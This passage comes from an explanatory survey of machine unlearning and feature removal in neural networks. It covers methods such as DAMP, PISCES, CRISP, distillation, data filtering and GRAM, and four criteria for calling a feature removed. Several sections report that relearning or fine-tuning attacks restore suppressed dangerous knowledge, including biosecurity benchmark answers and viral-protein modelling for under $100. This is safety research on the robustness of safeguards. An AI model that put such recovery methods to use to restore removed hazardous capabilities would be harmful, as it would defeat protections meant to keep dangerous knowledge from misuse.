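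*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) identified three attention heads in a vision transformer that concentrated on annotations on chest X-rays. In a test on 200 images, deleting the most prominent head changed 5% of predictions, and deleting all three changed 10%. Predictions changed at least as often for images without annotations as for images with them, so the deletions damaged the model generally and had no specific effect on its use of the annotations.

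The paper concludes that the annotation signal is spread over more components than the three it found. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if the network detected the annotations and barely used them for its diagnosis. Distinguishing the two explanations would require testing whether changing the annotation changes the diagnosis.

### Editing readers throughout an image classifier

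Instead of deleting units, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, edit readers at five depths of a network. They want an image classifier to lose a whole class, such as frogs, and keep the others. Their method, DAMP, does the following at each depth:

1. Average the activations for each class.
2. Subtract from the frog average whatever a weighted sum of the other averages can reproduce. Scale the remainder to length 1 and call it *q*.
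3. Train a linear probe to tell frogs from the other classes. If its accuracy is *p*, set *α* = (2*p* − 1) × depth/5, or zero if this is negative.
4. Replace the next layer's weights *W* with *W*(*I* − *αqq*ᵀ) and keep its biases.

The second step protects the other classes, because their averages have no component along *q*. The third makes the edits weak in early layers, which compute colours and textures that all the classes share, and stronger in later ones.

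The edited layer's response to *q* is (1 − *α*) times its original response. At the second depth, with a probe accuracy of 90%, *α* is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the layer keeps 68% of its response. By this formula, the response reaches zero only at the last depth, and only if the probe there is perfect.

A partial projection is reversible, unlike a full one. Multiplying the edited weights by *I* + (*α*/(1 − *α*))*qq*ᵀ restores the original weights. DAMP doesn't edit the network's first layer, so someone with the training images, including those of frogs, could in principle recompute *q* and *α* at the first edited depth, undo that edit, and work forward through the network without retraining it.

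For some networks, the researchers raised *α* by hand. The supplement to *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* reports that they added 3 to every *α* in a transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 object classes. When *α* is between 3 and 4, 1 − *α* is between −3 and −2, so the layer responds to *q* two to three times as strongly as before, with the opposite sign. This can stop the network from predicting the class, but it reverses the feature's effect instead of deleting the feature.

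The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, averaged over five runs that each removed one class. "Retrained" is a reference model trained from scratch without the removed class. "Output mask" leaves the weights unchanged and sets the class's output score to minus infinity while the model runs.

| Network | Measure (%) | Original | Retrained | Output mask | DAMP |
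|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | Forgotten class | 82.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Five-layer network | Other classes | 89.6 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 90.3 |
| ResNet18 | Forgotten class | 75.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet18 | Other classes | 84.8 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| Transformer | Forgotten class | 76.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Transformer | Other classes | 73.9 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 76.5 |

The output mask, which changes nothing inside the network, scores slightly better than DAMP on all three. DAMP can also make the network less accurate on the classes it keeps. When the researchers used DAMP to remove 5% of the Tiny ImageNet classes from the five-layer network, accuracy on the rest fell from 54.8% to 34.7%. With the output mask, it was 54.9%.

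Hatami and colleagues accept that accuracy can't show that a feature has been removed, and they also looked inside the networks. One check was of the final layer's bias. In the five-layer network, lowering the frog bias by 5.5 was alone enough to cut accuracy on frogs to 19%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 90%. Several rival methods, which train the network to forget, lowered this bias sharply. DAMP did not, but it never edits biases, so this result is no evidence that the frog feature is gone.

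In a more informative test, they trained linear probes on each layer and measured how much worse the probes became at telling the forgotten class from the others, then subtracted any loss in accuracy at telling the other classes apart. DAMP came closer to the retrained model than the rival methods did, both on this measure and in a comparison of activation patterns.

The edited model should be compared with a model retrained without frogs. Requiring a probe to score at chance would be too strict, because even a network that has never trained on frogs computes shapes and colours that partly distinguish them.

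These tests could support a claim of removal under one criterion, that linear probes recover no more information about the class than they do from a retrained model. But DAMP weakens responses to differences between class averages, and linear probes rely heavily on those differences. A nonlinear probe would be a harder test, as would a relearning test, which briefly trains the model further to see how quickly it relearns the class. Hatami and colleagues did not report a relearning test.

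### Editing what a language model's units write

Gur-Arieh and colleagues did run a relearning test on their own weight edit, which makes a language model lose a concept such as Harry Potter or baseball. They edit the MLPs, which earlier research had identified as a main store of factual knowledge. An MLP's output is a sum

*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …,

where *aᵢ* is the activation of one internal unit and *vᵢ* is the vector that this unit writes into the residual stream. The input weights determine *aᵢ*, and the output weights store *vᵢ*. The method, PISCES, changes only the output weights.

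A sparse autoencoder first breaks each *vᵢ* into features. To find those relevant to a concept, the researchers look at which words each feature makes more or less likely. For the concept "Culture of Greece", they kept a feature whose top words were variants of "Greek" and "Greece" and rejected one that mixed Greece with Italians, Egyptians and Tajikistan. Wherever a chosen feature is strong in a vector, they replace its value with a negative number and rebuild the vector. They leave the other vectors unchanged because every rebuild introduces a small error.

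The units that detect the concept therefore keep their input weights. A passage about Athens can still activate them, but they now push the model away from Greek words. As with the reversed response in DAMP, the signal remains but its sign has changed. A later layer could in principle still use it by reading it with the opposite sign. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also acknowledge that attention heads may store some of the knowledge, and PISCES doesn't edit those.

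The tests covered eleven concepts on two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 open questions per concept. In the relearning test, each edited model was trained on text about the concept, filtered to remove sentences that might answer the questions. If the right answers come back, the model probably still held them. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit the weights directly and were designed to change individual facts, while ELM and RMU fine-tune the model.

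| Method | Gemma, after erasure | Gemma, after relearning | Llama, after erasure | Llama, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 65.4 |

Editing the weights directly does not guarantee lasting removal. On Llama, MEMIT cut accuracy on the target concept to a quarter, but a short training run that left out the answers restored all of it. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning about as well as PISCES did, but it did much more damage to related topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the concept was Harry Potter. Accuracy on those topics fell to 38% of its original value, compared with 84.1% for PISCES.

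PISCES resisted relearning best overall, though accuracy on Llama still rose from 7.7% to 65.4%. This is good evidence that the edit suppressed much of the knowledge rather than removing it. The knowledge that did not return may be gone, or it may need longer training or different text to come back.

The test also lacks a reference model that had never been exposed to anything about baseball. Such a model might answer some easy questions after being given several articles on the sport, even if they didn't contain the exact answers. Without that model's score, one can't tell how much of the 65.4% was recovered knowledge and how much was new learning or inference.

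The quality of the autoencoder also limits the method. PISCES worked best for concepts with clear features of their own, such as golf and baseball, and worse for uranium, which had none.

### Training the detector to stay inactive

Changing the detector by formula would require knowing which weights compute the concept. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026) uses training to find them, so its method is retraining rather than a weight edit. Like PISCES, however, it selects its targets with sparse autoencoders and permanently changes the weights.

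For the biosecurity part of the WMDP benchmark, they ran two sets of 5,000 documents through the model, one on expert-level virology and the other on general biology. They selected features that were active on many more words in the virology texts than in the biology texts, with at least three times the total activation. They then trained some of the model's early layers to lower these activations on virology texts while keeping the model's activations on general biology close to the original. They used LoRA, which learns a small correction to each weight matrix instead of adjusting every weight freely.

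On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on ordinary biology questions fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. On Gemma-2-2B, biosecurity accuracy fell from 55.3% to 29.7% and ordinary biology accuracy from 55.3% to 54.5%. The models' writing about biology declined more. Llama's fluency score, on a scale from 0 to 2, dropped from 1.24 to 0.77, though RMU and ELM did worse.

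Ashuach and colleagues describe the result as successfully removing harmful knowledge, but they tested only the model's answers and the quality of its text. The training objective doesn't guarantee removal either. It penalises activity in the selected features, so a model could satisfy it by carrying the same information along directions the autoencoder doesn't pick up. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that residual information may persist.

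*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later tested CRISP on 18 concepts by retraining Gemma-2-2B on text that contained no direct answers to the test questions. Accuracy recovered and levelled off by the second pass through the text, as it had for RMU. The paper treats any such recovery as a sign that the information was suppressed rather than removed. Adding a training technique meant to make forgetting harder to reverse changed accuracy after relearning by only about one percentage point.

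## Retraining part or all of the network

CRISP retrains only some of a model's early layers. Other methods range from retraining just the last layer to retraining the whole network from random weights. The less of the old network a method keeps, the less of the old detector and reader can carry over.

### Replacing the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced a method called deep feature reweighting:

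1. Train a network in the ordinary way on data that contains the artifact.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the final activations into class scores, and freeze all the others.
3. Assemble a small set of examples in which the artifact is equally common in every class.
4. Train a new last layer on this set.

For the skin classifier, the third step requires photographs of malignant lesions with band-aids. Nauta and colleagues found none in the ISIC archive, so the developer would have to paste band-aids into images of such lesions.

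One test used Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. In the training data, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so the background is a useful shortcut. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and artifact where the network does worst. The table gives the results on Waterbirds and three other tasks, two of which use text.

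| Task | Artifact | Worst group, before (%) | Worst group, after (%) | Overall, before (%) | Overall, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comment | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

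Overall accuracy fell because it weights the groups as they occur in the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

A new last layer can achieve this because the earlier layers had already learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on data in which every bird had the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%.

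Suppose the final activations are two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird on land gives (1, −1). If the last layer has weights (1, 2), the score is 1 − 2 = −1, and the network incorrectly predicts "landbird". If retraining the last layer changes the weights to (2, 0), the score is 2, and the network correctly predicts "waterbird". The activations are still (1, −1), so a probe for the background works as well after retraining as before.

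The method retrains only the last layer and leaves unchanged the earlier layers, which detect artifacts such as an image's background. Its success shows that a network can largely stop relying on an artifact while still detecting it well. Anyone with the weights and some pictures labelled by background could train another last layer that uses the background again.

Freezing the earlier layers also limits what the method can correct, because a new last layer can only reweight what those layers compute. Standard image classifiers, for example, tend to classify objects by texture more than by shape. On pictures where the two conflict, an ordinary ResNet50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

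### Fine-tuning against a concept vector

A developer can use the artifact's concept vector to retrain more of the network. Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (A-ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced alongside P-ClArC, adds the artifact's signal to every photograph instead of removing it. It uses the same formula, *a* − *vv*ᵀ(*a* − *z*), but with *z* set to the average activation of the photographs with band-aids. At first, the network tends to classify every lesion as benign. The developer then fine-tunes the layers after the added layer. Because the band-aid signal is now the same in every photograph, it can't help these layers distinguish the classes.

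The earlier layers still detect the band-aid, and fine-tuning may only weaken the later layers' response to it. Suppose clean photographs are at 0 along *v*, photographs with band-aids are at 1, and a unit that gathers evidence for "benign" responds to *v* with strength 2. The added layer moves every photograph to 1, which makes the unit's sum too high by 2. Training can correct this by lowering the unit's bias or its response to *v*. Because the input along *v* is always 1, gradient descent changes both by the same amount, and each falls by 1 if no other weight compensates. The response ends at 1 instead of 0. If someone later removes the added layer, a band-aid will again count as evidence for "benign", at half its original strength.

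Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC) adds no layer. It fine-tunes the network to minimise

ordinary classification loss + *λ*(∇*s* · *v*)²,

where *s* is a class score or a weighted sum of several. The term in brackets is the sensitivity that Kim and colleagues measure, and *λ* sets how heavily training penalises it. For a linear reader with weights *r*, the sensitivity is simply *r* · *v*. The penalty therefore pushes the reader toward the state that the edit *W*(*I* − *vv*ᵀ) produces by formula, while the classification loss lets other weights adapt.

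A low penalty doesn't show that the feature is gone, because the penalty measures only how later layers respond to *v*. The earlier layers can keep computing the band-aid without raising it. The penalty also covers only small changes, so training could lower it by leaving a unit that reads *v* intact but holding its ReLU at zero, as the bias of −5 did in an earlier example.

### A comparison on scarce data

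Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and last-layer retraining with Group DRO and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). They left out A-ClArC because it is so similar to P-ClArC. Group DRO retrains the whole network with extra weight on the groups that have the highest loss. CFKD generates altered pictures that change the classifier's answer, and an expert judges whether the true class has changed as well. If it hasn't, the altered picture is added to the training data with its original label. In the experiments, a network trained on balanced data replaced the expert.

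The experiments were meant to resemble those in medicine, where data are scarce and an artifact may be almost perfectly aligned with the diagnosis. Most of the training sets had 800 pictures, with only 8 for each rare combination of class and artifact. In the "symmetric" sets, the artifact matched the class 98% of the time. In the "asymmetric" sets, only one combination was rare. The following table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and artifact. Methods that needed artifact labels were given correct ones.

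| Task and artifact | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness (symmetric) | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; watermark (symmetric) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender (symmetric) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Breast cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast (symmetric) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
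| Breast cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast (asymmetric) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; follicle size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets in the full study. In these experiments, it fine-tuned only the last layer, so it left every detector in the earlier layers in place.

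Last-layer retraining did much worse than in the experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues. Most of the networks had already memorised the 32 pictures used to retrain the layer, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely moved. Delzer and Bender note that pictures held back from the original training would probably have helped. They also fine-tuned the existing layer, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues train a new one from scratch, which would at least have started with errors to correct. On the follicle data, which had 93 pictures per group, the method raised average accuracy by about ten points.

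The rankings are also uncertain because, in most datasets, each rare group had only two validation pictures for choosing between versions of a corrected network. Accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a poor version can be chosen by luck. RR-ClArC was especially sensitive to its settings. When an automatic method supplied the artifact labels, RR-ClArC's score fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on the watermark task but rose from 79.6% to 86.8% on the brightness task.

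### Training a fresh network on the old one's outputs

In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). If the student starts from random weights, those weights don't contain the old detector or reader.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how much the starting weights matter. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and chose Korean as the ability to remove. They also trained a reference model on the English half alone. They then trained two student models to imitate the reference model on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

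Training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities *p* and the student's probabilities *q*. At each position in the text, this is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all possible next words. It is zero only when *p* and *q* are identical. The divergence fell close to zero for both students, so both behaved almost exactly like a model that had never seen Korean.

Lee and colleagues then trained each model on Korean text for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the reference model. A second experiment, which tried to remove multiplication and division instead, had the same outcome.

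Both students had the same teacher and training objective, and they ended with nearly the same outputs. Only their starting weights differed. The bilingual model's weights evidently still held something that made Korean easy to relearn, even after training had made its outputs closely match those of a model that knew no Korean. The training method and the resulting behaviour are therefore not enough to determine whether an ability is gone.

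A developer doesn't have the reference model, since making one takes the compute that unlearning is meant to save. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with a suppressed model. They used one of three standard methods to make the original model perform badly on the forget set, then distilled the result into a randomly initialized student. The students relearned much more slowly than the suppressed models, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data.

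The benefit of distillation depends on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all answers on the forget set, left the model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU, which trains the model's activations on the forget set toward a random direction, left it with 62% and 6.8%. Distillation made the RMU model more resistant to relearning, but the improvement was smaller than for the MaxEnt model.

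Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model instead of discarding it. Their method, UNDO, replaces each weight *w* with

(1 − *α*)*w* + *αβn*,

where *n* is random noise and *β* sets its size. At *α* = 0 nothing changes, and at *α* = 1 nothing remains of the old weights. With *α* = 0.6, the damaged model keeps 40% of each old weight. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the model to match the suppressed teacher. A higher *α* makes relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

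A student network trained from random weights can still learn a feature that its teacher ignores, if that feature predicts the teacher's outputs on the training data. Suppose a developer uses the ISIC archive to distil a skin classifier that has been corrected to ignore band-aids. Every lesion with a band-aid in the archive is benign, so a teacher that classifies the lesions correctly will label all of those images "benign", and the student can learn the old shortcut from these correct labels. To prevent this, the developer would need images that break the correlation, such as malignant lesions with band-aids pasted in.

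### Filtering the training data

The most thorough way to retrain is to discard the old network, remove the unwanted material from the data, and train from random weights. For the skin archive, this means dropping every photograph with a band-aid. The new network then has no examples from which to learn that band-aids mean "benign". It may still detect coloured ellipses, because it can learn about colours and edges from other pictures. If the developer starts from a pretrained network instead, it may already contain such a detector.

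*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering on language models by removing text about dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, from their training data. The resulting models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge, but their general abilities were unaffected. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). According to the University of Oxford, this fine-tuning used up to 25,000 papers on related topics, and filtering was more than ten times as effective as the best earlier methods.

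*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the effect of filtering on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the size tested in 2025, would cost less than $100. This assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset and the skill to use it.

Maiwald and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, mainly studied protein models. These models learn by predicting hidden parts of sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They can help biologists design proteins, but they could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. The group trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and some on data without viral proteins.

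Filtering mainly affected predictions for viral proteins. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries. In a model with 650 million parameters, this filter raised the prediction error on viral proteins by 0.161 nats, a unit based on the logarithm of the predicted probabilities. The error on other proteins changed by no more than 0.006 nats.

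Another test compared the models' rankings of mutations by effect with laboratory measurements. In the largest models, filtering lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 and left the correlation for other proteins almost unchanged. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of this loss, and the researchers could not establish a loss for any other single family.

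Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at ranking viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins.

But Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance by fine-tuning the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld. Even the largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart after $47 to $79 of computation, so filtering is a weak safeguard on its own when the weights and the missing data are both public. The fine-tuning used at most about 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the 315 billion used in the original training. Restoring performance cost more in larger models, but the researchers trained each model only once, so the exact trend is uncertain.

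These models had never learned about the withheld proteins, so they had no hidden knowledge to recover, yet they caught up after a short training run. Fast recovery in a relearning test therefore has to be faster than a reference model's to count as evidence that traces of the old knowledge remain.

Fine-tuning on related data can evidently restore some of the performance lost to filtering, even when the model never sees the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, and its correlation for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score without fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead.

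Filtering the training data changes what an attacker has to supply. Maiwald and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo most methods that suppress an ability after training, whereas a model trained on filtered data must get the missing knowledge from somewhere. This is a real obstacle if the data are secret or hard to assemble, but a small one for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public. An attacker may not need to fine-tune at all if the model can use documents supplied while it runs.

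### Confining knowledge to a removable module

Filtering has two practical drawbacks. A developer who wants one model with virology for trusted laboratories and another without it for everyone else has to train both. Filtering also requires accurately labelled training data, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that labelling is expensive at scale and that even a little mislabelled material could give a large model a dangerous ability.

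Another approach is to direct each kind of knowledge into a chosen set of weights. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between the company AE Studio and the AI developer Anthropic.

GRAM adds small modules to every MLP layer of a transformer, one for each kind of knowledge that the developer may want to remove. The layer's ordinary MLP is the core. The output of the layer is

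*E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*x*) + …,

where *x* is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the core, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the label on a text determines which weights learn from it:

- **Virology text.** The core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module, but it updates the core and the other shared weights only some of the time.
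- **General text.** Training always updates the core. In some batches it also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.

After training, the developer can delete the virology module from every layer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simplified account in which the shared weights are frozen while the model learns from virology text. In Roland and colleagues' main experiment, however, the shared weights learned from half of the virology batches. They may therefore hold some virology knowledge after the module is deleted, and only tests can show how much.

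The first test used two million children's stories on 48 topics, with modules for four of the topics. Roland and colleagues score a model by its compute ratio. A ratio of 0.78 on a topic means the model predicts stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model did after 78% of its training. They measured the ratio after removing a topic and again after fine-tuning on 128 stories from it. The table also includes MaxEnt, the suppression method that Lee and colleagues tested.

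| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.780 | 0.870 |
| GRAM | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.766 | 0.855 |
| MaxEnt | 0.961 | 0.934 | 0.840 | 0.983 |

The filtered models provide the comparison that PISCES's relearning test lacked. They scored 0.780 on topics they had never seen, because most of what helps to predict one children's story helps with another. Fine-tuning raised their score to 0.870 through new learning. GRAM's score rose by about the same amount, from 0.766 to 0.855, so there is no sign of extra traces of the topics in its core. MaxEnt's score rose to 0.983, well above that of the filtered models, which is good evidence that it had only suppressed the topics.

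Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, using separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to matching filtering, both before and after fine-tuning on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed field. One GRAM training run produced versions that would have needed five runs with filtering. A simpler alternative did about as well in this test. It trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and adds each field through a separate set of LoRA corrections.

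GRAM had a clear advantage when labels were missing. The researchers removed the labels from half the data. For filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabelled text as general text, while for GRAM they switched on every module for it. The compute ratio on removed fields was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both alternatives. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module specialises in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text, but they haven't tested this directly.

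In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both GRAM and filtering became more effective at removal as model size increased, measured against an ordinary model of the same size. In a post about the work, Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms.

GRAM's protection also depends on what the developer releases. Switching a module off only masks it and leaves its weights in place, while deleting it removes the weights, along with most of the detector and reader that formed in them. The fine-tuning tests represent an attacker with little data. Even after deletion, Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with much more data or computation, as with filtered models.

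The tests measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can carry out harmful tasks. No one knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Some dangerous knowledge may also overlap too much with useful knowledge for any method to separate the two. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to its production models and is not sure it ever will.

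## Four meanings of "removed"

Researchers have checked the methods described so far in four ways. They looked at outputs, trained probes, compared the altered network with a retrained one, or tried to bring the lost ability back. Each check rests on its own criterion of removal, and a network can meet one criterion and fail another:

- Silence: the output no longer shows the feature.
- Undecodability: no predictor of a stated kind can read the feature from the activations.
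- Equivalence to retraining: the altered network is indistinguishable from one trained without the data that taught the feature.
- Cost of recovery: bringing the ability back costs no less than teaching it to a reference model.

### Silence

Two inputs can differ only in one feature, such as photographs with and without a pasted band-aid. A network is silent about the feature on a set of such pairs if its output is the same for both inputs in every pair. For a fact in a language model, the set is a list of questions, and the model is silent if it never gives the right answer.

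A bias alone can silence a unit. Suppose a unit that gathers evidence for "benign" receives 2 from a band-aid and at most 4 from everything else in a photograph, so its sum before the bias never exceeds 6. With a bias of −7, the ReLU outputs zero for every possible photograph, although the unit's detector and reading weights are intact, as in the earlier example of a lowered bias.

With a bias of −5, the band-aid would have no visible effect if the other evidence were 3 or less. If that evidence were 4, the unit would output 0 without a band-aid and 1 with one. A test set without such photographs would not reveal this effect.

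Testing a language model involves a further choice about how to select each word, because the model outputs a probability for every possible next word. Suppose a model gives the forgotten answer a probability of 0.40 and a wrong answer 0.45. A test that always takes the most likely word will miss the forgotten answer, but users whose software samples from the probabilities will see it two times in five. Ren and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of current evaluations.

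The developer also has to decide which outputs count, because nothing in the network determines this. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

### Undecodability

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a measure that makes the second criterion exact. Let *Y* be whether a photograph has a band-aid, *A* the activations at one layer, and V a family of predictors, such as all linear ones. A predictor that gives the truth a probability *p* pays a penalty of −log *p*. Write *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *A*) for the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach by reading the activations, and *H*ᵥ(*Y*) for the lowest it can reach without them. The usable information is the difference:

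*I*ᵥ(*A* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *A*).

The band-aid is undecodable for V if this is zero.

The result depends heavily on V. The unit from the discussion of LEACE reads 0 in clean photographs and 1 or −1, equally often, in those with a band-aid. If half of all photographs have one, guessing 50% every time gives a log loss of 1 bit. No linear predictor does better, so the unit has zero usable information for linear predictors, but the full 1 bit for a family that can also take absolute values.

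Xu and colleagues compare this to encryption. A reader with unlimited computing power can learn as much about the sender's plans from an encrypted message as from the plain text, but a reader with ordinary computing power learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message creates usable information. The later layers of a network can do the same, so anyone claiming that a feature can't be decoded has to specify both the layer and the family of predictors.

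The criterion still fails when the family of predictors is very powerful, because even simple predictors can read features that a network never learned. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained linear probes on image networks with random weights. In one set of pictures, small copies of one letter formed the outline of a large, different letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier, identified each letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. They identified the colour every time in a set of coloured shapes.

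An untrained network passes on much of its input, and a band-aid in the skin archive is a brightly coloured patch, so a probe could probably find the band-aid in such a network. If "removed" means undecodable, then even a network that has never been trained on skin photographs would not count as free of the feature.

When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify one property, such as shape, probes became worse at reading properties that didn't matter for the task, but still did better than chance. A sensible version of the criterion is therefore that probes do no better on the altered network than on a reference model, as in the comparison with networks retrained without frogs.

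Undecodability can also be too lenient, because it concerns activations on particular inputs and the knowledge is stored in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes score poorly on models treated with RMU, while cleverly worded prompts can still extract the knowledge. They define removal in terms of the weights instead. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine training many models on data with the true year and many on data with the false one, then applying the same unlearning procedure *U* to all of them. If the procedure removes the fact, nobody can tell from a model's weights which year its data contained. In symbols,

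*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0,

where *θ* is the trained weights, *Y* is the answer, and *I* is mutual information, which allows predictors of any kind.

This avoids the problem with untrained networks, since random weights contain no information about the year. But it applies only to facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge, and a developer normally has data with only one version of the answer. Deeb and Roger therefore estimate the quantity indirectly, by trying to recover the facts.

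### Equivalence to retraining

The third criterion grew out of the European Union's right to erasure, which lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that machine-learning researchers often interpret this right as covering trained models too, though lawyers still debate whether it does.

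Let *D* be the training data, *F* the forget set, and *R* everything in *D* except *F*. Let *N* be the model produced by training on *R*, and *M* the model produced by training on *D* and then applying the unlearning procedure. Both models are random because training involves chance, for example in the starting weights. The procedure achieves exact unlearning if *M* and *N* have the same probability distribution for every choice of *D* and *F*.

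Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ by up to a chosen tolerance, under a chosen measure of distance. One common version, borrowed from privacy research, sets two small numbers, *ε* and *δ*. It requires that for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M* ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) Pr[*N* ∈ *S*] + *δ*,

and that the same holds with *M* and *N* swapped. Let *S* be the models that answer a certain question correctly, and suppose 20% of retrained models do. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.01, the unlearned model must then have between a 17.2% and a 23.1% chance of answering correctly. A procedure that always made the model fail would violate the definition.

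According to *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), some procedures provably meet this definition for simple models with convex losses, and for some deep networks if the developer changes the original training. Most work on deep networks instead tests by experiment whether a procedure meets the definition.

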